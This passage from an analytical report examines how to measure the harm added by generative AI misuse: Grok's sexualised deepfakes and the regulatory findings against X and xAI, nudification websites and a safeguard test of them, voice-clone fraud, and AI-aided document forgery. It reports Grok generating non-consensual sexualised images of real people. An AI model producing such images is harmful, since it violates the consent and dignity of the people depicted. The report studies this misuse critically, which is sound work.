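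Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia, France, Australia, Brazil and the United States began investigating. Seck and Maier report that investigations of X also opened almost immediately under the EU's platform and privacy laws. In the most detailed finding among these sources, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded on 11 June 2026 that X and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. Wu and colleagues report that the companies committed to quarterly reports and annual independent audits. The commissioner reserved judgment on whether these measures would work.

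The commissioner also declined to settle on a number of images. A regulator could find a violation without one, because each person's consent was missing whether there were a thousand pictures or three million. Evaluators need a count to compare Grok with other tools, but outsiders find it hard to get. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the head of technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked the group's research into such images.

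The episode also led to the EU's ban on nudification systems, although the ban doesn't cover pictures of people in ordinary bikinis. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fake bikini pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, among the images that caused the outrage.

### Websites made for nudification

Unlike Grok, which is a general chatbot, some services exist only to undress people in images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that the websites it studied drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. On 1 April 2026, 163 of these sites were accessible from the United Kingdom, and only two checked that users were adults.

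Just over half of the visits to the ten largest sites were direct, which usually means that the visitor typed the address or had saved it. Another quarter came from search engines. These visitors evidently had little trouble finding the right tool, which Mehta and colleagues' students had found difficult in 2023.

When the EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites in the EU were still online. Grüne (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens, attributes this finding to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and Indicator. The party had campaigned for the ban and was criticising the Austrian government for not enforcing it, but it describes the test specifically enough to be useful.

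The researchers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a person to the ten sites, and none refused it. Eight started the undressing process without payment, and five delivered a nude for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, mostly with a box to tick.

Using a photograph of a woman who doesn't exist is a sensible way to test safeguards without harming a real person, since the site can't easily tell that she isn't real. The test also shows that a novice could get a fake nude for free. The published summary doesn't include measurements of how realistic the nudes were or how long they took to make, so the test doesn't show whether these sites are better than Grok or a person with Photoshop.

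The ten sites had about 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. A year earlier, ten leading sites that Indicator tracks had just over 10 million. The two lists may contain different sites, so these figures don't establish that traffic nearly quadrupled. Nor do visits measure how many fakes were made, because some visitors leave when they see the price and others upload ten photographs.

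The fact that the sites were still online on the first day isn't much evidence about the ban's eventual effect. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the required regulators and that appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. The European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta for information about whether nudification apps were available on their services, according to The Brussels Times (2026). If the companies hide the apps, that would probably mainly affect new users, because half of the visitors to the largest sites already know the address.

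### Voices on the telephone

Fraud with cloned voices is well documented. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 report of a scheme against Fideuram, an Italian wealth manager, in which criminals combined cloned voices of executives with faked message threads. Marchal and colleagues include an earlier case in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call on which scammers used generative AI to impersonate several of his coworkers.

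In both cases the voice was only part of the deception. The messages in the Fideuram scheme could make a mediocre clone more believable, and on the video call several people who looked familiar seemed to confirm the same request. A listening test with isolated clips would underestimate the chance that such a voice deceives someone.

Confirming that a voice was cloned doesn't show that the misuse required cloning. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The US communications regulator fined the person responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call played a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made about as easily. An impersonator would have more trouble posing as an executive who isn't famous and answering questions from colleagues who know his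 voice.

Fraud statistics are harder to interpret than single cases because a reported "AI voice scam" may not have involved a cloned voice. Investigators may have confirmed a clone, the victim may only suspect one, or the scammer may have used no clone and relied on a poor phone connection and the victim's fear. Counting all of these reports as cloning fraud would exaggerate how much the models contribute.

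Victims' suspicions are a particularly poor guide to whether a scam call used a cloned voice. In Barrington and colleagues' listening experiment, people judged 61% of cloned voices to be AI-generated, but also 33% of real ones. Suppose 1,000 people get a scam call, 100 of the calls use a clone, and the victims judge voices as well as those listeners did. They would suspect AI in 61 of the cloned calls and 297 of the others, so 83% of their 358 suspicions would be wrong.

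Real victims could be wrong more or less often than this. A man who was certain he heard his daughter may accept no explanation except a voice clone, even if the caller was a sobbing stranger. Another victim may never learn that a voice was synthetic and so report an ordinary impersonation. Police could reduce both errors by keeping any recordings and by noting what the victim believes separately from what an investigator has confirmed.

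### Forged documents and receipts

Companies that check documents see forgery attempts that the news never reports. Entrust, which sells identity verification, classified 57.46% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024 as digital forgery. Wu and colleagues cite this figure but warn that it comes from one commercial service and doesn't isolate generative models. Digital forgery also includes licences altered by hand in Photoshop. The figure covers only identity checks, so it isn't evidence about restaurant receipts or photographs of dented cars.

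Entrust's figure is a share of the forgeries it caught. If image models make forgeries that pass checks more often, the better fakes will be missing from the data, and a company could report falling fraud while its losses grew. An insurer can find some of the fakes that its normal check missed by fully investigating a random sample of the claims it has already paid, although an excellent forgery might pass that investigation too.

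Part of any increase in forgeries may also be unrelated to image models. Dufour and colleagues found that fake official documents were surprisingly common in fact-checked misinformation and seemed to be growing more common before the end of 2023, when image generators still had trouble with text. They mention fake vaccine exemption cards and suggest that tools for making mock documents had become easier to get. An evaluator who saw forgeries increase in 2026 would have to account for that older trend before attributing the increase to a new model.

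Document fraud doesn't always depend on a convincing image. Wu and colleagues, drawing on accountants' guidance, describe a common form of invoice fraud in which criminals get into a supplier's correspondence and change the payment instructions. The customer expects an invoice from that supplier and may pay it without looking closely. An image model could produce a neater invoice, but getting into the supplier's email is probably harder.

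### From incidents to uplift

To estimate uplift from such records, an analyst has to know which tool made a fake, and this is rarely certain. WIRED's database of AI use in elections included a video of a hired stage actor that somebody had mistaken for AI. Watermarks can help when they survive. According to Wu and colleagues, Google's detector helped expose a generated picture of a senator in hospital. But a missing watermark proves little, because many models add none and converting or copying the file can remove one.

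An analyst would also need to know what the same person would have done without the model. Some of the people who asked Grok for a bikini picture would have gone to a nudification site instead, and a few might have used Photoshop, but most would probably have done nothing. Investigators could ask the people they identify how they chose the tool, how long the fake took and what else they had tried. The answers would be imperfect, since an accused person has reasons to play down the effort, but an evaluator would still learn more about uplift from a few hundred such interviews than from another count of several million images.
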